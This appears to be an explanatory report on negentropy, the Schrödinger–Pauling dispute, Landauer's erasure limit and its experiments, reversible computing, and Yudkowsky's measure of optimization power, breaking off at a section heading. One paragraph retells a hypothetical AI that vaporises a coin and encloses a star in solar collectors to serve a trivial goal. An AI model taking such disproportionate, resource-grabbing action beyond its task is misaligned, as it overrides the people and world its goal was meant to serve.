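# Negentropy, the efficiency of intelligence and the limits of an AI spreading across the universe

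## What is negentropy, and do living things feed on it?

Negentropy, short for negative entropy, is the difference between the most entropy a physical system could have and the entropy it has now. Entropy is roughly a measure of how many microscopic arrangements of a system's parts would look the same from outside. A system below its maximum entropy can drive an engine, build a structure or run a computer, and the size of the gap limits how much of this it can do. Once the system reaches its maximum, no engine can draw work from it and only random jostling continues. The word dates from the middle of the twentieth century and has since spread from physics into biology, information theory and writing about artificial intelligence.

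Two claims about intelligence depend on the idea of negentropy. According to the first, the second law of thermodynamics, by which total entropy never falls, favours the growth of life and intelligence, because living and thinking things use up negentropy faster than dead matter does. The second is that an AI efficiently pursuing almost any goal would seek every source of negentropy it could reach, and would therefore spread through the cosmos, converting matter as it went. People often confuse the first claim, which is about how matter tends to behave, with the second, which is about what an agent with goals would choose. An AI might fill the galaxy even if physics did not favour intelligence at all. Both claims need a more exact definition of negentropy than "order", and much of the confusion in this area comes from not having one.

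### Counting arrangements

Entropy began as a quantity that engineers could measure with a thermometer. The German physicist Rudolf Clausius coined the word in 1865, while working on the theory of heat engines, and defined a change in entropy as the heat that enters a body divided by the body's absolute temperature. Melting a gram of ice takes 334 joules at 273 kelvin, so the gram gains about 1.2 joules per kelvin. What the quantity actually was, nobody knew until Ludwig Boltzmann connected it with atoms. In modern notation his formula is

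S = k ln W

where W is the number of microscopic arrangements (microstates) that fit what an observer can tell about the system from outside (its macrostate), and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts a pure number into joules per kelvin. The logarithm is there because arrangements multiply when two systems sit side by side, while entropies should add.

*A few exciting words* (Bawden and Robinson, 2014), a review of how entropy and information are related, illustrates the formula with a bottle of blue ink poured into a tank of water. Vastly more arrangements of the molecules look like evenly pale blue water than like a small dark cube in one corner, so random motion spreads the ink out and practically never gathers it again. On Boltzmann's account, the second law is just a statement about these odds. With only 100 gas molecules in a box, the chance of finding them all in the left half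 is about one in 10³⁰, and a real box holds more than 10²² molecules.

The American physicist J. Willard Gibbs generalised the formula to S = −k Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each microstate, to cover cases where some microstates are more likely than others. If all W microstates are equally likely, this reduces to Boltzmann's version. In 1948 the engineer Claude Shannon, who was studying telephone and telegraph signals, arrived at nearly the same expression, H = −Σ p log₂ p, for the uncertainty about which message a source will send. Shannon's unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. He called H "entropy" too. According to a story that some historians doubt, John von Neumann had told him that he would win every argument if he used the word, because nobody understood it.

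Bawden and Robinson quote the physicist Donald MacKay, who held that Shannon's entropy and thermodynamic entropy coincide only if the probabilities range over the states of a physical system in thermal equilibrium. The equilibrium condition is probably too strict, since physicists now apply Shannon's form to systems out of equilibrium as well. But the probabilities do have to be those of a physical system's microstates, rather than, say, of letters in a telegram. Shannon's entropy is then thermodynamic entropy in different units, with one bit equal to k ln 2, or about 9.6 × 10⁻²⁴ joules per kelvin. A megabyte file has a Shannon entropy of at most eight million bits, whereas a gram of the silicon in the chip that stores it has a thermodynamic entropy of around 7 × 10²² bits at room temperature.

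This definition is awkward because W depends on what the observer can tell apart. Two beakers of water that look identical to one observer may differ to another with a better thermometer, which changes the count. Some physicists have concluded that entropy is subjective. This report needs only the milder reading that entropy is relative to a description. Once the description is settled (these volumes, this energy, these instruments), the entropy is as objective as a length.

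### The work in the gap

Write S_max for the largest entropy a system could have, given its energy and whatever walls or other constraints hold it. Then negentropy is

J = S_max − S

which is zero at equilibrium and positive everywhere else.

A partition confines one mole of gas (6 × 10²³ molecules) to the left half of a box. Removing the partition lets each molecule be on either side, which doubles its possibilities. The confined gas was therefore short of its maximum entropy by exactly one bit per molecule, and J was 6 × 10²³ bits, or 5.8 joules per kelvin. If the partition is instead a sliding piston, the gas can do work as it expands. Suppose the box sits in a heat bath at 300 kelvin. A heat bath, such as the night sky, is a body so large that taking in or giving out heat does not change its temperature. As the gas slowly pushes the piston across the box, heat flows in from the bath and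 keeps the gas at 300 kelvin. A gas of N molecules does NkT ln 2 of work, here about 1,730 joules, which is enough to lift a 70-kilogram person two and a half metres.

The gas has the same energy at the end as at the start, because the energy of an ideal gas depends only on its temperature, which did not change. All the work came from heat drawn from the bath. The gas contributed its negentropy and lost it in the process. If someone had simply pulled out the partition, the gas would have expanded into the empty half without doing any work, and it would have ended in the same state with the negentropy gone. The work each bit yields also depends on the temperature of the bath. With gas and bath both at 30 kelvin, the same 6 × 10²³ bits would yield only 173 joules.

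Engineers and chemists usually do this accounting with free energy, the part of a system's energy that can become work when the surroundings (the "bath") are at a given temperature T. For a system of energy U and entropy S at fixed volume, the free energy is F = U − TS, and the most work anyone can get as the system runs down to equilibrium is the drop in F. (At fixed pressure, the usual case in chemistry and biology, Gibbs energy takes the place of F.) If the system runs down without doing any work, its energy falls from U to U′, the difference passes into the bath as heat, and the bath's entropy rises by (U − U′)/T. The system's own entropy changes from S to S′, so total entropy increases by (F − F′)/T. This increase is the negentropy of system and bath taken together, so the available free energy is T times that negentropy. Dissipation wastes free energy by turning it into heat, which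 raises total entropy.

S_max depends on which constraints one counts as fixed. A lump of coal in a sealed room full of air seems to be in equilibrium and may stay that way for centuries. But if someone lights the coal, it burns, which shows that the room was a reservoir, a finite store that can supply work until it reaches equilibrium. Similarly, a tank of hydrogen gas at room temperature holds far more negentropy if nuclear reactions are allowed as well as chemical ones. How much work a piece of matter can supply therefore depends partly on which processes are available to extract it.

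### What the Earth gets from the Sun

The Earth receives sunlight from the Sun's surface, which is at about 5,800 kelvin, and radiates infrared light to space as a body at about 255 kelvin would. Averaged over a year, the energy going out matches the energy coming in to within one per cent, so the planet keeps almost none of the energy it receives.

The difference is in the number of photons that carry the energy. A typical thermal photon's energy is proportional to the temperature of the body that emits it, so for every photon of sunlight the Earth absorbs, it has to emit about 23 infrared photons to get rid of the same energy. Thermal radiation has an entropy of about five bits per photon at any temperature, so for each photon absorbed, about five bits arrive and nearly 120 leave. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts in total, so it exports a net 6 × 10³⁷ or so bits of entropy per second.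 Most of that comes from sunlight warming rock, sea and air, and plants capture only about a thousandth of the energy.

Energy alone can't sustain life. If the Sun were replaced by a sky that glowed evenly at 255 kelvin in every direction, the Earth would take in as much energy as it does today, but it would come to equilibrium with that sky and nothing could live on it. Boltzmann had the essential idea in 1886, when he wrote that organisms struggle for the entropy made available as energy passes from the hot Sun to the cold Earth, rather than for raw materials or energy, which are both plentiful. *Negative Entropy for Living Systems* (Gnaiger, 1994) reprints the passage.

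### Schrödinger's claim

Schrödinger, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, made the idea famous in *What is Life?* (1944), a short book based on his public lectures in Dublin. In dead matter left alone, motion soon stops, temperatures even out and chemicals that can react do so. An organism keeps going for far longer by eating, drinking and breathing, and Schrödinger asked what it gains from them. He concluded that it feeds on "negative entropy". He ruled out matter because one nitrogen atom is as good as another, and energy because an adult body contains about as much of it from one year to the next. Every process in a living body produces entropy, and if this entropy built up, the body would drift to equilibrium, which is death. He then put the point less paradoxically, saying that metabolism rids the organism of the entropy it cannot help producing. His negative entropy is −S, which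 he read as a measure of order. It differs from the gap J only by a constant, as long as S_max stays the same.

These ideas were less new than their later reputation suggests. In *What Is Life? Revisited*, the philosopher Nicholson (2025) traces the puzzle of life and the second law back to Hermann Helmholtz and Lord Kelvin in the nineteenth century. He finds the solution stated plainly in 1928 by the chemist Frederick Donnan, a friend of Schrödinger's, who held that the "free or available energy" of the environment was the sole source of life's activity. The thermodynamics was also a digression in Schrödinger's book, which was about how genes stay stable.

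Physicists objected at once. In 1946 Francis Simon, a former colleague at Oxford, pointed out that the argument could not explain why people have to eat organic compounds and can't live on charcoal. Schrödinger replied in a note added to the 1948 edition. He wrote that he would have used free energy if he had been writing only for physicists, but he feared that lay readers would not distinguish it from energy. He granted Simon's point about charcoal, but observed that coal together with the oxygen needed to burn it is also a highly ordered state in the physicist's sense. He also took back the joke about the menus. The energy in food does matter, because the body gets rid of entropy by giving off heat and must continually replace that heat. Nevertheless, in his 1991 foreword to the book, Roger Penrose still listed the belief that we eat to gain energy among the errors of people who should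 know better.

### Pauling, Perutz and what is left

The harshest criticism came in 1987, in a volume for the centenary of Schrödinger's birth. Nicholson reports that the chemist Linus Pauling judged the thermodynamics "vague and superficial" and thought Schrödinger had made a "negative contribution" to biology by bringing in negative entropy. The molecular biologist Max Perutz, who titled another of his attacks *'What is Life?' Fiction, Not Science*, thought that whatever was true in the book was not original.

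Pauling objected that Schrödinger never defined the system whose entropy he was discussing. A cold-blooded animal sealed in a capsule that lets heat through but not matter will live for a while. During that time its free energy must fall, but its entropy may rise or fall, and nobody can tell which without more information. Free energy is therefore the quantity that tracks survival. Perutz took up Simon's further point that the entropy change of the reacting substances themselves plays only a small part in the body's chemistry.

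The figures for sugar support Simon's point. When a body oxidises a mole of glucose (180 grams) under standard conditions, the free energy released is about 2,880 kilojoules. About 2,800 of these appear as heat, and only about 80 come from the carbon dioxide and water having more entropy than the glucose and oxygen did. Nearly all the new entropy therefore appears in the surroundings, when the heat reaches them, and little of it comes from the loss of order in the food.

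That does not refute Schrödinger, provided we count the surroundings, as he did at least in the note. Gnaiger, who presented the dispute as an imaginary conversation assembled largely from the three men's printed remarks, worked out when the two descriptions agree. An organism's entropy changes because processes inside it produce entropy, at a rate that is never negative, and because heat and matter carry entropy across its boundary. In an adult in a steady state, these two contributions must cancel. If the adult also does no work on the outside world, the Gibbs energy taken in as food equals the temperature multiplied by the net entropy sent out. A resting person who gives off 100 watts at around 300 kelvin exports about a third of a joule per kelvin each second, or 3.5 × 10²² bits. The number is the same whether we call this feeding on free energy or feeding on negative entropy. The equality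 fails for a growing child or someone carrying bricks upstairs, so free energy is the safer measure in those cases.

So living things do feed on negentropy, in the sense that they need a constant supply of free energy and must shed entropy to stay as they are. But this barely distinguishes them, since candle flames and whirlpools also persist by dissipating free energy. As Simon's charcoal example shows, a supply of free energy is useless to an organism without the chemical machinery to use it. The supply won't necessarily produce that machinery, though proponents of a hypothesis called dissipative adaptation think it sometimes helps to.

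### The word and its other meanings

Schrödinger wrote "negative entropy", which the French-American physicist Léon Brillouin shortened to "negentropy". Brillouin took up the idea around 1949 through Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. Citing Schrödinger, Wiener had defined information as the negative of entropy, which gave it the opposite sign from Shannon's. In *The Negentropy Principle of Information*, Brillouin (1953) wrote the entropy of a system as S = S₀ − I, where I is the information someone has about the system. He argued that an experiment that yields information must raise entropy elsewhere by at least as much. He used this principle to argue against Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that violates the second law by sorting molecules.

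The new word had a mixed reception. Anta (2023), in *Information, meaning and physics*, says that Brillouin promised to use Shannon's technical concept of information but slid into the everyday one, somebody's knowledge about something. The philosophers John Earman and John Norton, whom Anta cites, went further and argued that Brillouin's I is a quantity of entropy under an odd label that explains nothing. Wilson (1968), in *Entropy, not Negentropy*, also traced the confusion to Brillouin's own work, before biologists took up the term. *Negentropy*, a dictionary entry in Principia Cybernetica Web, advises against the term because it has led people to think that information processing can defeat the second law. These are fair complaints about the link with knowledge, but they don't affect the gap S_max − S, which is well defined under any name.

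Statisticians use the same word for something else. For them negentropy is the distance of a probability distribution from the normal distribution, or bell curve, with the same mean and variance. The form is identical, a maximum minus an actual value, because the bell curve has the greatest entropy of any distribution with a given variance. A flat distribution falls short of it by about a quarter of a bit. Engineers use this to separate mixed signals, such as two voices on one recording, and no heat or work comes into it. (The two meanings do touch in one place: the velocities of gas molecules at equilibrium follow a bell curve in each direction.)

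Negentropy is also used loosely to mean order, complexity or organisation in general, so that a city or a symphony has a lot of it. But this kind of order can have very little thermodynamic value. A pack of cards in a known sequence has 226 bits more negentropy than a shuffled one, and at room temperature that is worth less than 10⁻¹⁸ joules of work, about the energy of one photon of ultraviolet light. In a 1953 letter to Brillouin, which Nicholson quotes, Schrödinger doubted that information and negentropy should be equated at all. He gave as examples a steam engine, a cat, an oak tree and the body of his friend the physicist Max Born, and wrote that the thermodynamic value of their organisation was "insignificant" beside what it means to us.

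## What is the least energy a computation must use?

A computer is a physical machine, so the second law of thermodynamics applies to it as it does to a steam engine. Most physicists now think that computation itself has no minimum energy requirement, although erasing information takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit at room temperature. Physicists took more than a century to reach this view, mostly by debating a thought experiment called Maxwell's demon.

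### Where the demon pays

In 1867 James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being at a trapdoor between two chambers of gas at the same temperature. The being watches the molecules and opens the door so that fast ones collect on one side and slow ones on the other. One chamber warms, the other cools, and an engine can run on the temperature difference. If the door is light enough, the being does almost no work, so it seems to create negentropy using only its knowledge of the molecules.

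Marian Smoluchowski showed in 1912 why a mechanical version of Maxwell's demon would fail. A door light enough for one molecule to push open soon reaches the temperature of the gas. It then flaps at random and lets molecules through in both directions. This left open the case of a being that observes the molecules before it acts. In 1929 Leo Szilard simplified that case to an engine with a single molecule.

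The molecule moves about in a box held at temperature T by a heat bath. An operator slides a partition into the middle, finds out which half the molecule is in, and attaches a weight to the partition. The molecule's impacts then push the partition through the empty half like a piston, lifting the weight. This is the earlier piston example with N = 1, so the expansion yields kT ln 2 of work. The operator then removes the partition, which returns the box to its original state. If nothing else had changed, the engine could keep turning heat from a single bath into work forever, which the second law forbids. So at least k ln 2 of entropy must appear somewhere in each cycle.

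Brillouin argued that the demon must create entropy when it measures where a molecule is. Inside a box at one temperature, thermal radiation is the same in every direction, so the demon cannot pick out a molecule by the light already there and needs a torch. A photon energetic enough to stand out from the background creates more entropy than the demon can recover by knowing where the molecule is. Dennis Gabor made a similar argument. In *Too Good to be True*, the philosopher of physics Norton (2025) objects that information plays no part in this calculation, which only works out how much entropy is created by making a signal visible above thermal noise. Another weakness is that Brillouin considered only measurement by light.

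In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, asked which operations force a computer to give off heat, and concluded that they are the ones that discard information. His colleague Charles Bennett later applied this to the demon, as Oliver Penrose had done independently. Bennett argued that measurement need not dissipate energy in principle, and he designed clockwork and magnetic devices that would register the molecule's position with arbitrarily little dissipation. But after each cycle the demon's memory holds a record, "left" or "right", which the demon must clear before it can reuse that memory. Clearing it takes kT ln 2 of energy, exactly the amount of work the engine produced. In *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, Bennett (2011) adds that Szilard's own detailed mathematics puts the entropy increase at the resetting step, although most readers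 thought Szilard attributed it to the measurement.

A demon with a million blank memory cells can run Szilard's engine a million times before it has to erase anything. It fills one cell per cycle and extracts a total of a million times kT ln 2 of work from the heat bath. This uses up the blank cells, so a blank memory is itself a reservoir of negentropy, holding one bit per cell.

### The Landauer limit

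The limit follows from the second law in a few lines. Take a memory cell with two states, 0 and 1, that are equally likely and equal in energy and internal entropy. Its entropy is k ln 2. Resetting it to 0 leaves one possibility, with entropy zero. Total entropy cannot fall on average, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. A bath at temperature T that absorbs heat Q gains entropy Q/T, and so

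Q ≥ kT ln 2

Erasing one bit takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin, and at least 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules at 2.725 kelvin, the temperature of the microwave radiation that fills the night sky. One watt is therefore enough for at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures a second at room temperature, and about 110 times as many if the heat is released into that radiation. At any temperature, erasing one bit uses at least one bit of negentropy.

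The limit applies to random bits. If a second copy of the bit exists, a machine can clear the first by subtracting the second from it. Adding the copy back would undo this, so the step need not give off any heat. A machine that ignores the copy and does an ordinary reset still gives off kT ln 2. Bennett calls such an operation wasteful because it raises the entropy of the surroundings without lowering that of the data, which had none. Most erasure in an ordinary computer is wasteful in this way, because the intermediate results follow from the inputs.

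The kT ln 2 limit also assumes that the cell's two states are alike. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation*, a 2025 review of the experiments, describes a test in which erasing took less work than kT ln 2 because one state was roomier than the other. A cell that ends in the roomier state keeps some of the entropy itself, so the surroundings have to take less. The entropy also need not leave as heat. It could instead scramble the arrangement of some other material, which amounts to using up blank memory elsewhere.

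### Testing it

No thermometer can detect 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, and nobody tested the limit for fifty years. Experimenters got around this by tracking a small particle under known forces and calculating the heat from its path.

In *Information and thermodynamics* (2015), Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto fully describe the first test, which they and their colleagues had published in 2012. Their memory was a glass bead two micrometres across, floating in water. A laser beam switched between two points about a micrometre apart ten thousand times a second, creating two wells that could hold the bead. The bead stored a 0 in the left well and a 1 in the right. At full laser power, the barrier between the wells was over 8 kT high, and the bead would cross it by itself about once every 3,000 seconds. To erase the bit, the team lowered the barrier to about 2.2 kT, moved the water cell so that drag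 pushed the bead left, and then raised the barrier again. They repeated this a few hundred times at each of several speeds, with the push lasting from 5 to 40 seconds.

The average heat fell as the push lasted longer. A curve through the data, extended to an infinitely slow erasure, gave 0.72 kT, compared with the theoretical limit of kT ln 2, or about 0.69 kT. The limit holds only for the average, so some single runs gave off less heat, and a few even absorbed heat because a random kick from the water happened to carry the bead the right way. The average left out failed runs, up to one in twenty, in which the bead ended in the wrong well. It also left out the heat from moving the barrier, which the team did not measure but estimated from simulations at about a tenth of the limit.

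Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, eliminated the failures by using wells that existed only in software. Every 10 milliseconds a camera located a fluorescent particle 200 nanometres wide, and a computer applied the voltage needed to push it as a real pair of wells would. With a barrier of 13 kT, the erasure was complete and took 0.71 ± 0.03 kT of work in the slow limit. They then raised and lowered the barrier in the same way but without the sideways push, so the particle ended up in either well at random. This took 0.05 ± 0.03 kT of work. The control is the more informative result because the handling was nearly identical and only the merging of two states into one was missing.

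Later tests used hardware more like computer memory. Hong, Lambson and colleagues (2016), in *Experimental test of Landauer's principle in single-bit operations on nanomagnetic memory bits*, reset magnets less than 100 nanometres across. One magnetic field removed the barrier between "up" and "down", and a second field at right angles to it tipped the magnet into the state they wanted. At 300 kelvin the average of five trials was (6.09 ± 1.43) × 10⁻²¹ joules, about twice the limit. They describe this as agreement within two standard deviations, though the gap is slightly more than two, and attribute the excess mainly to small misalignments among the magnets. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum Landauer Erasure using magnetic tunneling junctions*, tested the building blocks of a type of memory that keeps its contents when the power is off. They obtained (4.1 ± 2.0) × 10⁻²¹ joules,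 which is nearer the limit but has an uncertainty about half as large as the figure itself.

All the room-temperature tests were slow. Gaudenzi, Burzurí and colleagues (2017), in *Quantum-enhanced Landauer erasure and storage*, looked for a faster memory in a crystal of magnetic molecules at 1 kelvin, where each molecule holds one bit in the direction of its spin. A sideways magnetic field let the spins tunnel through the energy barrier between the two directions instead of climbing over it. Erasing a bit took (1.18 ± 0.33) × 10⁻²³ joules of work, against a limit of 0.96 × 10⁻²³ at that temperature. The team estimated by extrapolation that the spins settle in about 200 nanoseconds, so erasure near the limit should be possible at close to that speed, but they did not time an actual erasure.

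In *Fooling the Landauer bound with a demon biased thermal bath*, Dago and Bellon (2026) describe an experiment that seems to beat the limit. They stored a bit in a microscopic springboard that bends left or right, with an electronic controller supplying the two wells. They set the controller to switch wells slightly late, after the springboard had passed the midpoint. Each late switch took a little energy out of the springboard and cooled it, and erasure then took only 78 per cent of the limit. This doesn't violate the second law, because the controller is in effect a small Maxwell's demon. To switch late, it has to store a bit recording which well the springboard came from, and the measured work leaves out the energy needed to erase that bit. If the delay were made very long, the measured work would drop to zero and the controller would account for the whole kT ln 2.

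### Norton's objections

The figures from the other experiments also exclude the laser, the camera, the electronics and the magnets, which use vastly more energy than the bit does. Physicists generally consider this exclusion sensible, but John Norton thinks it hides the largest use of energy.

He has two main complaints. *A Hot Mess* (Norton, 2019) argues that the usual derivation misuses Boltzmann's formula. A gas molecule wanders between the two halves of its box, but a memory cell that stores a 1 stays at 1, and would be useless if it didn't. Giving the cell a probability of one half describes somebody's ignorance of its state, so the cell has no k ln 2 of thermodynamic entropy to lose. On his account, the entropy comes from the standard erasing procedure, which starts by lowering the barrier and letting the cell wander. Erasure itself only requires moving the cell from wherever it is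 to 0.

The physicists Jordan and Manikandan (2019) reply in *Some Like It Hot* that setting a cell to 0 takes different actions depending on whether it holds 0 or 1. Whatever chooses the action must have a record of the bit, so the information has only moved. Bennett had given much the same answer to John Earman and Norton, who had proposed a demon that runs one routine after finding the molecule on the left and another after finding it on the right. Each routine can clean up after itself without dissipating energy. But both then return to the same first instruction, where two possible histories merge into one state, and this merging dissipates as much energy as a reset. Norton replies that this argument generalises from how computers happen to work, and that nobody has proved every possible eraser must work that way.

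For a random bit in a symmetrical memory, though, Norton's own recent calculation gives the same number as Landauer's principle. The laws of mechanics preserve the volume of the set of states a system might be in (Liouville's theorem). A fixed procedure that takes both 0 and 1 to a single reset state must therefore end in a region at least as large as the two original regions combined. If those two regions are equal in size, the procedure creates at least k ln 2 of entropy. Norton disagrees with Landauer about biased bits, such as one that is almost certain to be 0. He denies that erasing them creates less entropy. He also objects that Landauer's principle explains nothing, since anyone who already accepts that the second law applies to the demon needs no further principle to show that the demon fails. Bennett largely grants this and defends the principle as a teaching aid. The objection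 doesn't affect the limit, which is as secure as the second law.

The other objection is more serious if it is right. Heat makes anything on the scale of molecules move randomly, so a process that creates no net entropy is as likely to run backwards as forwards. Boltzmann's formula gives the odds that a step is complete rather than undone as e^(ΔS/k), where ΔS is the entropy the step creates. Odds of 20 to 1 require k ln 20 of entropy, or about 3k, which is more than four times the Landauer limit. Norton applies this to every step of a computation, whether or not the step erases anything. The minimum energy would then depend on the number of steps rather than the number of erasures, and a computer could not reduce it by avoiding erasure.

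Jordan and Manikandan answer that an outside force does the pushing, so the bit does not have to rely on fluctuations to reach its destination. Norton responds that the outside force comes from fields and circuits, which jiggle as well. The fullest reply is a proof by Myrvold (2020), in *Shakin' All Over*, which allows for fluctuations and does not assume that any process is perfectly reversible. If one procedure takes two distinguishable states to the same final state, with dissipations δ₁ and δ₂ (measured as entropy), then

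e^(−δ₁/k) + e^(−δ₂/k) ≤ 1

Both can equal k ln 2. If an engineer reduces one to 0.1k, the other must be at least 2.35k. The average can never be less than k ln 2.

In *On Norton's "…Shook…" and Myrvold's "Shakin'…"*, Myrvold and Norton (2023) agree that their results are compatible. Myrvold counts the entropy created in the memory and its heat baths, while Norton also counts the entropy created in whatever drives them. So the Landauer limit is a true lower bound on the energy needed to erase a random bit, but a real machine will use more than that to make sure that it moves forwards. The extra energy depends on how often it has to do this.

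### Computing without erasing

Ordinary logic often discards information. An AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three inputs. A reversible version keeps both inputs and flips a third bit if they are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up holding the AND of the other two, and applying the gate again returns it to 0. Gates like this are enough for any computation.

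They have an obvious drawback. Every intermediate result stays in memory, which soon fills up with leftovers, and erasing the leftovers would cost exactly what the gates had saved. Bennett published a way out in 1973 (Yves Lecerf had found the mathematics ten years earlier, to little notice):

1. Run the computation forwards with reversible gates. The memory now holds the input, the answer and the leftovers.
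2. Copy the answer into blank cells. This is reversible, since subtracting the original from the copy would make the cells blank again.
3. Run the computation backwards. The leftovers turn back into blank cells, as does the original answer, and only the input and the copy remain.

Computer scientists call the third stage uncomputing. It works for any computation that keeps its input, because the input determines all the leftover data, so clearing that data doesn't require moving any randomness elsewhere.

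In a long computation, a reversible computer needs extra steps to clear intermediate results. Suppose f turns one large number into another, and the task is to apply it 128 times in a row, starting from X. An ordinary computer overwrites its working memory with each application and gives off waste heat each time. A reversible computer first goes through the three stages above to get from X to f(X) with no leftovers, which counts here as one step. A second step takes it from f(X) to f(f(X)). The memory now contains X, f(X) and f(f(X)). The computer no longer needs f(X), so it clears it with a third step, which is the first step in reverse, making three steps for two applications of f.

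The computer can repeat the trick with "apply f twice" as the single operation. Doing that operation twice and then undoing the first one applies f four times in nine steps. Each further doubling triples the number of steps, so seven doublings reach 128 applications in 3⁷ = 2,187 steps, with about 11 times the memory that one application needs and, in principle, no waste heat. Each step runs f once forwards and once backwards, so the machine does nearly 4,400 runs of f where an ordinary computer does 128. Extra memory can save much of that time. A computer with room for all 128 intermediate results can compute them in order and then clear them from the second-last back to the first, which takes only 255 steps.

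Some direct evidence suggests that operations which erase nothing can go below the limit. One example is Jun and colleagues' control run. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle*, a 2019 review, reports another, an electrical experiment that moved charge across a resistor without losing any known information and dissipated much less than kT ln 2. According to Bennett, living cells copy DNA into RNA almost reversibly, and the enzyme that does the copying sometimes slips back a step.

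### What still costs something

The copy of the answer needs blank cells, and so does any new information from outside, such as a reading from a sensor. When the blank cells run out, the computer must erase something. An answer of one terabyte, 8 × 10¹² bits, costs about 2 × 10⁻⁸ joules to erase at room temperature, whether the computer took a second or a thousand years to find it. (If it still has the input, it can get rid of the answer for nothing by computing it again and subtracting.)

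Dealing with errors takes more energy because they never stop. When heat or a cosmic ray flips a bit, the machine gains randomness that does not follow from its input, so running the computation backwards will not remove it. A machine that reverses after an error also follows different steps from the ones it took, and ends with meaningless data instead of blank memory. It therefore has to correct errors as it goes, which means recording them somewhere and erasing the record.

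Correcting errors requires little energy in principle if they are rare. One random flip in every 10¹⁵ operations adds only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ bits of entropy per operation. Reaching that minimum is harder, because error correction constantly fills check cells that nearly always record "no error". Resetting each cell separately would dissipate kT ln 2 per cell, even though the cells hold almost no information. A machine could use less energy by first compressing the records reversibly into a few cells and erasing only those, but the gates that do the compression also make errors. Higher energy barriers help against heat, as each additional 2.3 kT makes a random hop about ten times rarer, and a machine that raises and lowers its barriers slowly can recover most of the energy. Higher barriers do little against cosmic rays. Bennett described the thermodynamics of error correction as a subject in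 its infancy. The case he had worked out in detail was a toy model of the enzymes that proofread DNA.

The heat also depends on speed. In the bead experiment, the heat above the Landauer limit was about 8 kT divided by the length of the push in seconds, so a ten-second push gave off about 0.8 kT more than the limit. Jun and colleagues and Dago and Bellon found the same inverse relation with different equipment. A slow reversible step also follows this rule but has no minimum heat, so its heat approaches zero as it slows down. Halving the speed of such a step halves its heat, so two machines at half speed do the same work as one at full speed with half the heat. This gives anyone short of energy a reason to want more hardware. Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli designed a computer that would run at a constant speed with no dissipation, using collisions between perfect billiard balls as its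 logic gates, but it would have to be completely isolated from heat and noise.

Speed also matters in judging Norton's figure of 3k of entropy per step. The figure applies if the machine must make sure each step is complete before it starts the next, and a reversible computer doesn't have to. Bennett imagined one that drifts at random, like a speck of dust in water, back and forth along the single path its gates allow, until it falls into a trap at the end. Norton is right that this drifting creates entropy, just as a gas does when it expands into an empty box. But by his own formula, the entropy for a path of n steps is k ln n. For a trillion steps that is about 28k, and a trap that holds the machine with odds of 20 to 1 adds 3k. The total is about the least entropy that erasing 44 bits can create.

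A random walk takes about n² jumps to cover n steps, which at a billion jumps a second means some 30 million years. A slight forward push makes the machine much faster. If each step forward releases a thousandth of kT, the same machine finishes in a little over three weeks. It creates 0.001k of entropy per step, about 700 times less than it would by erasing one bit at every step.

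## Can intelligence be measured in thermodynamic terms?

The least energy a computation needs depends on how many bits the machine erases and how reliably it moves forwards. Neither depends on whether the machine is proving a theorem or shuffling random numbers, but a thermodynamic measure of intelligence would have to distinguish between the two tasks. Researchers have tried to base such a measure on how unlikely an agent's achievements are, how useful its memory is, how many futures it keeps open and how accurate its predictions are. None of these quantities measures intelligence, although one of them appears in a theorem about the energy wasted by useless memory.

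### Bits of optimization

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a measure called optimization power in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Rank all the possible outcomes by how much an agent prefers them, and count those at least as good as the one it got. Then

optimization power = log₂ (N / N_good)

where N is the number of possible outcomes and N_good is the number at least as good as the actual one. Opening a safe that has a million possible combinations, only one of which works, takes about 20 bits. If a thousand of them worked, it would take 10.

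Yudkowsky also called this quantity the negentropy of a system relative to a preference ordering. The match with physics is exact when an agent reliably gets a system into one of the N_good states, each equally likely. The system's entropy is then log₂ N_good bits, its maximum is log₂ N, and the gap S_max − S is the optimization power. But thermodynamic entropy counts every microscopic arrangement, whereas optimization power counts only the differences the agent cares about. Yudkowsky's example is a switch, in an unknown position, that decides whether the world is saved or destroyed. Forcing it to "saved" moves one bit of entropy from the switch to somewhere else, perhaps into a photon of waste heat that flies off into space. The agent doesn't care about the photon, so the result is better by its standards even though total entropy has not fallen.

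The Landauer limit for setting that switch would be the same if it controlled a porch light, so the number of bits doesn't reflect what is at stake. It doesn't reflect difficulty very well either, as commenters on *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out. One imagined an AI whose only goal is to stop a certain coin from landing heads. It vaporises the coin, then builds a shell of solar collectors around a star to power its checks that the coin is gone. This counts as only about one bit of optimization. Another observed that a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous bank account gains more optimization power than Einstein.

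A third reader compared two tasks that each require an output of ten million bits. In one, no two neighbouring bits may be the same. In the other, the bits must make a pleasant song when played as an MP3 file. Only two strings solve the first task, so it takes 9,999,999 bits of optimization, while the song takes fewer because many songs are pleasant. Yet a few lines of code can solve the first task. Yudkowsky replied that it looks easy only to a mind that sees the pattern at once, and that it would be the harder of the two for anyone guessing at random. He is right, but this means that bits of optimization measure how rare the solutions are and are a poor guide to the intelligence of the mind that finds one.

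Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which depends on the resources an agent uses and the range of problems it can solve. The formula for optimization power includes neither, so he did not equate it with intelligence. The formula also needs a baseline. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several such measures, assumes a default probability distribution for what would happen if the agent did nothing special. A thermostat that holds a room at 20 degrees scores several bits if the room could otherwise have been anywhere between 0 and 40, and none if it would have stayed at 20 anyway.

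### The price of accurate beliefs

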